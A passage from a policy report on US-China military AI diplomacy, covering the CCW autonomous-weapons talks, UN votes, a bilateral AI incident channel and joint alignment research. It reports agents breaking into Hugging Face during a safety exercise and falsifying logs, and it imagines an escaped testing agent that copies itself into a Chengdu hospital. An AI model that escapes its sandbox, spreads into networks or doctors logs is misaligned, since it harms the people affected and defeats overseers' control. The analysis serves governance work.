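Support for moving on to negotiations still grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states, not including China or the United States, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). These included 66 members of the CCW, just over half of the convention's 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a single opponent could still block them. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" the rule. But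 a treaty without the main military powers would leave out most of the countries likely to build the weapons.

### What the chair's draft contained

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the fullest statement of what governments had provisionally accepted. It opens by describing weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, a description that China questioned in March 2026.

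Most of the prohibitions apply the existing law of war. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise impossible to use lawfully, and they may not aim autonomous weapons at civilians. They also may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. This last rule is the most useful because it gives a commander something to check before launch. A drone that usually picks the right target but sometimes fails in ways nobody understands could break it without being inherently indiscriminate.

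The draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways for states to achieve this. It said states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. It should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, for example by learning during the operation, and it should attack only military objects within a defined perimeter.

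Two of these measures match China's concerns about weapons that cannot be stopped and weapons that learn beyond human expectation. But China proposed banning only weapons that have all five of its characteristics, which include these two faults. The chair's draft treated each fault separately, so a state that fielded a drone with no off switch and no way to disable itself would be ignoring the guidance even if the drone chose its targets well. The draft was weaker in that it said only that states "should" take these measures, while China had proposed an outright prohibition for its much smaller class of weapons.

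Several parts of the December draft did not survive the following nine months:

| Provision in December 2025 | What happened by September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| States refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully | The chair dropped the paragraph on 3 September |
| States use the weapons only against military objects | The restriction was gone from the July draft |
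| A weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters | France named limits on such changes among the elements missing from the final report |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | American and Turkish delegates cited the final wording as "control and human judgment" |

The loss of the restriction on targets alarmed the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to confine autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank is always military, but a civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and may be carrying schoolchildren again when the weapon arrives. The ICRC also wanted to ban weapons that target people, since it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which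 a machine would reliably recognise the wounded and those trying to surrender.

The new word order in the last row of the table removes "human" from directly in front of "control". This probably helped the Americans to accept the word "control", which they had resisted in March. It also allows a reading in which a computer exercises some of the control. The United States still conceded something, since its delegate afterwards praised the group for explaining why both control and human judgement were necessary.

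### "Lethal" and "identify"

Governments had argued about the word "lethal" for a decade. Taken literally, it excludes an autonomous weapon that can only injure, such as a robot that fires rubber bullets, or one that can only disable equipment. The law of war makes no such distinction, and critics add that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, lists Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland among the states that wanted to drop the word. China and the United States insisted on keeping it, as did India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea and Ukraine, arguing that the group's mandate was about *lethal* autonomous weapons.

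The chair kept the word "lethal" but tried to reduce its effect. In September 2025 he proposed that it meant able to cause death, which would still have excluded a robot with rubber bullets. That definition was gone by December, leaving a sentence under which a weapon still counts even when used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy an empty radar station. A drone with an explosive charge is therefore covered whatever it attacks, but the status of a weapon that cannot kill is unclear.

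Beijing and Washington probably wanted the word for different reasons. China linked it to keeping long-established weapons out of the category, while the United States counted some of them in. The American choice has a tactical advantage, because it makes little sense to propose banning a whole category that includes guns that have protected sailors for decades.

"Identify" caused more trouble because delegations used it in two senses. Some took it to mean recognising an object that matches a description, as when a munition compares its camera images with stored images of a tank. Others took it to mean writing the description. Two research institutions that attended the 2025 session, the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University, warned that the second meaning would radically narrow the text, since few weapons create their own target descriptions. The ICRC suggested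 keeping the word and explaining it in a separate paragraph, which is roughly what the group did.

The chair settled the question on the last day of the final session, 4 September 2026, when he read his understanding into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, his reading matched France's: a weapon is autonomous if people give it only a category of target and it finds the objects itself. The table applies each meaning to four weapons:

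| Weapon | If "identify" means writing the description | If it means recognising a match | On the chair's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile aimed at one particular tank | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Munition that searches for a type of tank | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at any incoming missile | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
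| Drone that learns for itself which vehicles are hostile | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The chair added that the test was what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them. A ship's gun with an automatic mode therefore appears to count even when its crew aims it by hand. This test differs greatly from China's 2018 definition and went against the Chinese delegate's argument in March about target parameters. However, the chair's statement is only an aid to interpretation, and the group called the whole description a working one, open to change.

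### The report of 4 September 2026

With time running out, the chair stopped the clock that evening, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting continue past its deadline while the official date stays the same. Delegates adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday.

Turkey's delegate had already said that, in Turkey's interpretation, every "must" in the text restated states' existing obligations, control and human judgement did not mean constant supervision, and the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty. An interpretation like this would let a government accept almost any text. Other delegations complained about what the text had lost. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week, the Austrian delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the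 last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control.

The United States was among the most satisfied countries. Its delegate welcomed the description of the weapons, which the group had long failed to agree on, and asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. To build confidence, the Americans also proposed that governments voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law of war to these weapons. For cooperation with China, this may be the most practical American idea in the process, because it needs neither a treaty nor an agreed definition. It would also demand very little of an insincere government, since each government would choose what to disclose.

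The report recommended that the Review Conference, which the CCW's members hold every five years, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group would do next.

### Votes in New York and at the summits

Under the consensus rule, a state that dislikes a proposal can wait for another state to block it, which makes it hard to tell what governments think. Votes at the UN General Assembly are more revealing, since no state has a veto there and the resolutions are not binding. Austria and other countries have brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, every year since 2023. The table also includes three summits on responsible military AI, a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Each summit ended in a non-binding text.

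| Date | Text | Result | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | The Hague summit, call to action | About 60 states endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | First Committee resolution | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Seoul summit, blueprint for action | 61 states endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | First Committee resolution | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | For | Abstained |
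| November 2025 | First Committee resolution | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | A Coruña summit, declaration | 35 of 85 states endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| October 2026 | First Committee resolution | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Against | Abstained |

The United States voted for the resolutions under Biden and joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in opposing them under Trump. Changes in the resolutions account for part of the difference. In 2023 the Assembly was mainly asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which a country opposed to a treaty could accept, whereas in 2026 the committee called for negotiations. Even so, a Chinese official wondering how long an American position lasts would find evidence in the table for what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem.

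China abstained all four times, probably in part because it regards the CCW as the proper place for the subject and does not want a rival process in New York. Abstaining also fits a government that says it wants a treaty but prefers not to help start one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, and Kania made almost the same diagnosis in 2018.

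China stopped endorsing the summit texts before the United States did. It backed the general text at The Hague but refused the more detailed one in Seoul, even though the Seoul text called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle Xi accepted in a statement with Biden two months later. By February 2026 neither country would sign. The Hague call to action is the only text in the table that both supported, and it is among the vaguest.

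### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

Two weeks before the conference, the United States proposed that the experts spend another five years writing a non-binding instrument. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, drawing on Newsweek, summarizes the American paper of 4 November. The United States argued that governments can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changes, while a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would apply only to the states that ratified it. It also argued that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons strike indiscriminately or cause excessive injury, and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians.

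The argument about speed fits poorly with a plan that would take five years, when campaigners and the ICRC were asking for a treaty within one year. The point about updating is better, since governments rarely amend treaties. The complaint about separate regimes would also apply to the CCW's five existing protocols, because each state chooses which ones to join, and the United States has joined them all. The claim about evidence is stronger, because a ban based on predicted harm is harder to defend than one based on a record of injuries. However, the blinding-laser protocol banned a weapon before armies had used it widely.

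Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead proposed to begin negotiating rules at once. Russia blocked the agenda before anyone could debate either plan. It objected to how observers such as the European Union and campaign groups took part, and demanded that they speak only at the end. No other state backed the demand, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

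Russia had used this method before. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 became informal after Russia made its agreement to the rules of procedure conditional on limits for observers (Varella 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). The next year's meeting, in a shortened format, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Campaigners suspected that in 2026 Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. The dispute used up time that the conference needed, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that it had prevented any review of states' compliance with the convention's existing rules.

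Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The group of experts will spend two years "elaborating" an instrument and will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Nakamitsu as saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed". In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

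Both could be right because the mandate is to *elaborate* an instrument. Governments that want a treaty had asked for a mandate to *negotiate*, which would have implied a binding result. Elaborating an instrument still goes further than the old mandate, which covered only its elements. The United States avoided any commitment to binding rules but got two years instead of the five it had asked for. The governments that wanted a treaty got a drafting process with no guarantee of the outcome.

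### What China did at the conference

Press accounts of the conference name Russia, the United States and Israel as the opponents of binding rules and barely mention China, though some of its conduct is known. China did not join the seven countries that proposed immediate negotiations. It did not back Russia's demand about observers, although it often sides with Moscow against Western governments at the UN. It also accepted the two-year mandate, which a Chinese objection would have blocked under the consensus rule.

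The result is close to the "mutually acceptable mandate" that China had requested in September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) records that China's delegate had also supported new rules for emerging technologies. An open legal form suits China, which supports a binding instrument "when conditions are mature", because it does not have to decide yet whether they are. This does not show that China shaped the compromise, since any text acceptable to both Austria and the United States would probably have left the legal form open.

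Meng Xiangqing, head of the Chinese delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, had gone further in May of that year. He said China opposed the *development* as well as the use of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, in the Party-owned Global Times, reports his answer. In 2018 China's delegation in Geneva had proposed a ban only on use, so the remark could be a significant extension. But Meng was answering questions at a conference, and China's statements to the CCW that September did not repeat the point.

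Much also depends on what counts as human control. The Chinese delegate suggested in March that a person can control a weapon by setting the parameters of its targets. By that definition, a munition that hunts for tanks unsupervised is under human control, and China could build thousands of them while opposing uncontrolled weapons. The American formula has the same weakness, because a commander can exercise "appropriate" judgement before launch and none afterwards. An army could therefore field much the same weapons under either government's wording.

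The new mandate will make it harder for China to leave its position open, because the experts must recommend a legal form by 2028.

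## Talks between the two governments and the channel for AI incidents

Talks between the United States and China need only two governments to agree, whereas any one of 128 can block a decision in Geneva. But for much of the time since 2023, one or the other has had little interest in talking. Three years of summits have produced one shared sentence about nuclear weapons and an agreement to set up an AI incident channel.

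### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and Beijing announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

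The dialogue met only once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The governments published separate accounts. The Americans called the discussion candid and constructive, and said they had explained their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese also called it constructive, but they wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and they recorded a formal objection to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

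People who attended the talks remember them as a failure. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and had soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. They had some reason for suspicion, because the Biden administration had cut off China's supply of the best AI chips in October 2022. The mismatch between the delegations that Brookings described probably also made the talks harder, since a diplomat responsible for relations with North America will naturally focus on those relations.

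Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi went further at their last meeting, in Lima, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the sentence in their accounts of the meeting. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but it is narrower than that. An AI system could analyse satellite data, conclude that missiles are on their way and recommend a launch within six minutes. If a president with no time to check the analysis agreed, a person would still have made the decision, as the statement requires.

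The sentence does well on one of the four questions, since a machine that could launch missiles by itself would plainly break it. That makes it a commitment, and the only one on AI that Xi and an American president have made in matching words. Both sides gave up very little by making it. The United States had written a similar rule into its nuclear policy in 2022, and Kania observed that the Chinese military dislikes delegating authority even to its own officers. Outsiders cannot check whether either side is complying, because no government lets a rival inspect its launch procedures.

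### How the subject came back

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue and found it uninterested. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Xi raised AI as one of several areas for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The Diplomat could not establish how the White House had responded (*Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’*, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) opened with fentanyl and rare earths.

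The administration changed its mind because of Mythos, a new AI model that the American company Anthropic withheld from general release in the spring of 2026. Officials in both capitals worried that whoever had such a system could break into banks, hospitals and government databases. On 10 May, days before Trump flew to Beijing, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like the ones it already had with China in other fields, though its form was undecided. But Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

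The two leaders agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks, and the details followed in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI, trade and investment for hours. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* quotes Bessent as saying that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents. China answered the proposal within a week. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, noted that export controls, which had dominated the Geneva meeting two years earlier, were not on the agenda for the AI discussion.

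The negotiators had also changed since 2024, with the officials who manage trade now handling AI. He Lifeng has far more authority than a department head at the Foreign Ministry, and a finance minister and a vice-premier who meet every few months can settle things that diplomats would have to refer to their superiors. But this arrangement also ties the AI talks to the trade truce, which runs out in January. If the truce collapses, the officials needed to maintain the AI channel will be busy with tariffs.

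By the time Xi reached Washington, he and Trump had roughly swapped the positions their governments held in Geneva. Xi told Trump on 24 September that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi added that they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", a polite objection to export controls. Trump wrote on social media the same day that he wanted the technology kept "exactly where it is", The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’*. Two days later, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

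Xi did not call for slower AI development either. When American technology executives did so that month, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". China's leaders seem to want to keep humans in charge of AI while developing it as fast as they can.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Trump and Xi signed no joint document on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes their summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. There are separate American and Chinese lists of the summit's outcomes. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, and the Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

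| | White House | Xinhua |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Agreement on that name | The leaders "agreed to use the term" | None listed |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
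| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The rest of the wording is so close that negotiators must have agreed on a common text, and each side then used its own name for the technology. Both lists refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments recognize an earlier one, probably the New York talks.

Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports his reason, that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry was more guarded. Its spokesperson told reporters that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could talk further "to seek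 consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This wording implies that they had not yet agreed on the term, so the White House probably overstated what Xi had accepted.

The disagreement over "super intelligence" (SI) matters because researchers have long used the term for an AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. If an official applies that meaning, the channel covers very few systems, or none, but if the official treats SI as a synonym for AI, the channel covers a faulty chatbot. The White House explains the term as "the applicable emerging technologies", which does not help anyone choose between the two meanings.

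The word "incident" is also ambiguous. The Chinese version, which the Chinese business site Yicai printed, uses *shijian* (事件), a neutral word that fits an accident or an attack. In New York, Bessent spoke of "national security incidents", which suggests attacks. CBS News called the arrangement an AI safety channel, but neither government's list contains the word "safety". The problem of translating *anquan* did not arise, but only because the two sides did not specify what kind of danger they meant.

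### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November in New York, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences.

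This was the first time that either government had given the dialogue a working agenda. It also brought the argument from Geneva into the bilateral talks. Bessent spoke of "human judgement" while Xi speaks of "human control", and the American delegation spent much of 2026 trying to replace "control" with "judgement" in the weapons negotiations. Exchanging testing methods would also require some openness from a president who had said he was not looking to open anything up. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, replied in general terms at the same event. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) quotes him as saying that both countries gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation.

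Whether the promised November round took place depends on what the governments meant by an exchange. The Korea Times took it to be the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, which happened on 19 November. If the governments meant a session where officials worked through an agenda like Bessent's, there is no public evidence that one was held. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on 17 November, and noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

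The presidents met for about an hour, then had an unplanned lunch. Afterwards China announced that both sides would write an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and would cooperate more on AI and drug control, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The White House had not yet published its own account. Washington had tightened its chip controls that Monday, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither the Chinese account nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips. The only other results on AI were separate statements by Bessent and Xi about human control and military decisions.

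The two governments have given more detail about their trade talks than about their AI talks. The Board of Trade, which they set up at about the same time, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the date and the next step, The Straits Times reported. The governments have published no date, list of participants or document for the AI talks, which may have happened in private or may have been replaced by the presidents' conversation. The channel's rules also remain unpublished, and the governments will have another chance to settle them at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

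### What a channel would need

Installing a telephone line is easier than deciding when someone must answer it, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collects several specialists' views on that decision.

The governments first have to define an incident. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it. After an attack, governments would mainly use it to deny responsibility or to help trace criminals whom neither side controls.

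Accidents of the kind an incident channel would handle have already happened. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. In both cases, the agent's owner and the network's owner were in the same country or in friendly ones. If an American agent breached a Chinese network, or the reverse, the victim would have to consider whether it was under attack.

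The two governments can only tell each other about AI incidents they know of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Existing rules do this unevenly. A 2025 California law gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the reports go to the state's emergency office, which does not conduct foreign policy. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set shorter deadlines of one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most other networks. But they require the operator of the affected network to report, and that operator may not be the company whose AI caused the incident.

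The governments would also have to decide which incidents to report to each other. Triolo would expect a notification when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold is easier to apply early, since officials can often confirm that an agent got in before they know what it did. But it could produce many calls about harmless intrusions, which officials would probably start to ignore. Chan's would produce few calls, and some would come too late. The governments could combine the two by sending routine messages about access and urgent ones about harm.

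The channel would also need people to answer it. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps within the two countries' AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Engineers would understand a message better than diplomats but, unlike diplomats, could not speak for their governments. Sisson argues that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or comparably critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders, so the technical staff would need a fast way to alert them.

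The last requirement is secrecy, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on it. A useful warning describes how the AI system behaves and how it got into a network. A rival may learn from these details what the system can do and where other networks are weak.

### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an autonomous agent that looks for weaknesses in software. The agent gets out of the test network through a badly configured server, finds a password leaked online, and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies itself onto the machines that hold laboratory results, and they stop working.

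The hospital notices first. Its staff go back to paper, postpone operations and, if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, report to the authorities within an hour. Investigators find traffic coming from rented servers in Virginia. They can tell that the intruder is skilled and came from America, but not whether anyone sent it. The company may not know that anything is wrong, especially if its agent has altered the logs, as the agents at Hugging Face tried to do.

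The first message is therefore probably a question from Beijing to Washington. The American duty officer needs a list of companies that run such agents and the authority to call them at night. Without a domestic reporting rule, the officer can only ask for information, and a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing until they know more. Under California's rule, the company could take up to 15 days to report to the state if it judged that nobody was in imminent danger, which is longer than a hospital can wait for its laboratory.

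If the company finds the fault and stops the agent, Washington has to decide what to tell Beijing. The Chinese need to know that the intrusion was an accident, which servers and accounts the agent used, and how to recognise and delete its copies. They do not need the model or the details of the test. Deciding whether to disclose the software flaw that let the agent spread inside the hospital is harder. If Washington withholds it, other Chinese hospitals stay exposed to any copies still running. But since 2021 Chinese law has required makers of network products to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials would fear that a flaw they disclosed could reach China's intelligence services while hospitals in Ohio were still using the same software. Washington could give the software's maker a day or two to write a patch and then share that, but this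 would delay the warning, and a skilled engineer can often work out the flaw from the patch.

Beijing has to decide whether to believe the answer. The apology alone is weak evidence, because a government that had attacked the hospital would also call it an accident. Instructions for finding and deleting every copy would help the hospital, and they are also stronger evidence, because an attacker who handed them over would wreck its own operation.

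The reverse case raises a new difficulty because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. If an agent built on a Chinese model enters the computer systems of a hospital in Ohio, the person running it may be in Beijing, Brazil or Ohio, and the company that trained the model will have no logs and no way to switch the agent off. The September texts do not settle whether China should notify anyone about an agent it neither runs nor can see. The most likely rule is that the country where the agent is running has to warn the other, which would not cover agents running in third countries.

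### Warships and unanswered telephones

In a September 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and lead to war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless. An AI incident channel would do much the same for an escaped agent, but the 1971 agreement had a clearer threshold because people seldom disagree about whether something is a nuclear weapon.

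The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with more ordinary dangers. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed one another so aggressively that they sometimes collided, as destroyers did in the Sea of Japan in 1967. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, not to shine searchlights at the bridge, and to give advance warning of dangerous exercises. They left out a minimum distance between ships because they could not agree on one. They reported incidents to each other through naval attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review them. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the yearly meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other military contacts stopped.

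The agreement worked partly because it was modest. It did not limit the size of either navy, and captains who had been frightened by a near miss had their own reasons to follow it. The AI talks could easily borrow its yearly review of cases and its practice of banning particular acts. Each government could, for example, forbid companies to test hacking agents on machines connected to the open internet. But an AI agent, unlike a warship, may belong to a company that the government does not command, and its victims may not know where it came from.

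The United States and China have had less success communicating in a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to make an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to him. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that the hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms. In August 2022 China cancelled several regular military talks after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. When an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call and his Chinese counterpart declined. The cancelled talks resumed only after the Woodside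 summit.

Some of the reasons for China's silence on emergency lines may not apply to AI. Beijing objects to American patrols near its coast, and its officials have argued that emergency lines encourage the patrols by making them safer. China has no similar interest in leaving the United States uncertain about a runaway AI agent, which could as easily be in a Chinese hospital as an American one. But a Chinese duty officer who cannot speak until the Party's leaders have decided what happened will be unable to answer in an AI incident too. Beijing has also repeatedly cut contacts to show displeasure, and could do so again after new chip controls or a dispute over Taiwan.

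At the September summit the two governments also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, which Xinhua said would be concluded "as soon as possible." The memorandum would matter for AI if an agent got into a military network, because the officials on the AI line might not be allowed to discuss that network.

The closest precedent for the new channel is the ministerial dialogue on cybercrime that Barack Obama and Xi set up in September 2015. It included a hotline for cases in which one side thought the other was responding too slowly. Ministers met three times in a little over a year. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue in 2017 with a new one, which met once. It lapsed through turnover rather than because of a crisis, as the people who had set it up left office and their successors did not continue it.

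Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. An incident channel is for when that no longer holds. Kelly and colleagues call for a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and the easiest way to form one is to use the line when nothing is wrong. Operators on the Washington-Moscow link have traditionally sent each other test messages every hour. The September texts don't provide for such tests, but two technical desks could start them without waiting for a definition of super intelligence, and would learn within a day whether the other side was answering.

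## Joint research on AI alignment

The incident channel covers the hours after an AI agent has gone wrong. Alignment research could make such incidents rarer, and a method for keeping agents under control would work equally well in both countries. But the same method might make an agent more useful to an army or a spy agency, so each government has to consider how much joint research would help its rival.

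Calls for joint research can refer to different activities. Scientists in the two countries often write papers together, and they have agreed several times on which problems most need work. Institutions can also use the same tests and written procedures, though shared tests are rare. Companies or laboratories could work together on a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability yet reached, but there is no public sign of this.

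### Papers with authors in both countries

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of these joint papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010, but grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate of the period.

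Joint US-China papers are still a small part of AI research. At NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, Wired counted 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. Their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that place. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the figures don't cover the period since ChatGPT's release. They also counted a paper with American, British and Chinese authors once for Britain and once for China. Most American safety papers have no foreign author.

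Joint papers require almost nothing from governments, which don't have to agree on anything for the research to go ahead. The papers often grow out of personal ties, for instance when a doctoral student moves from Beijing to California and keeps working with a former supervisor. Researchers may first have to check a partner against sanctions lists. The papers therefore show that scientists can work together during a trade war, but they reveal very little about whether either government wants them to.

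### What scientists have asked for together

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to write joint statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers four meetings up to July 2025. The dialogues are Track 2 (unofficial) talks, so participants cannot make commitments on behalf of their governments.

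| Meeting | Main requests |
| --- | --- |
| Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should register models above a certain capability. Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers about any of these. |
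| Venice, September 2024 | States should prepare jointly for emergencies, developers should show their own authorities that systems will not cross the Beijing "red lines", and governments should fund independent research on checking such claims. |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances before deployment, countries should agree on red lines that others can check, and governments should invest in safer ways of building AI. |

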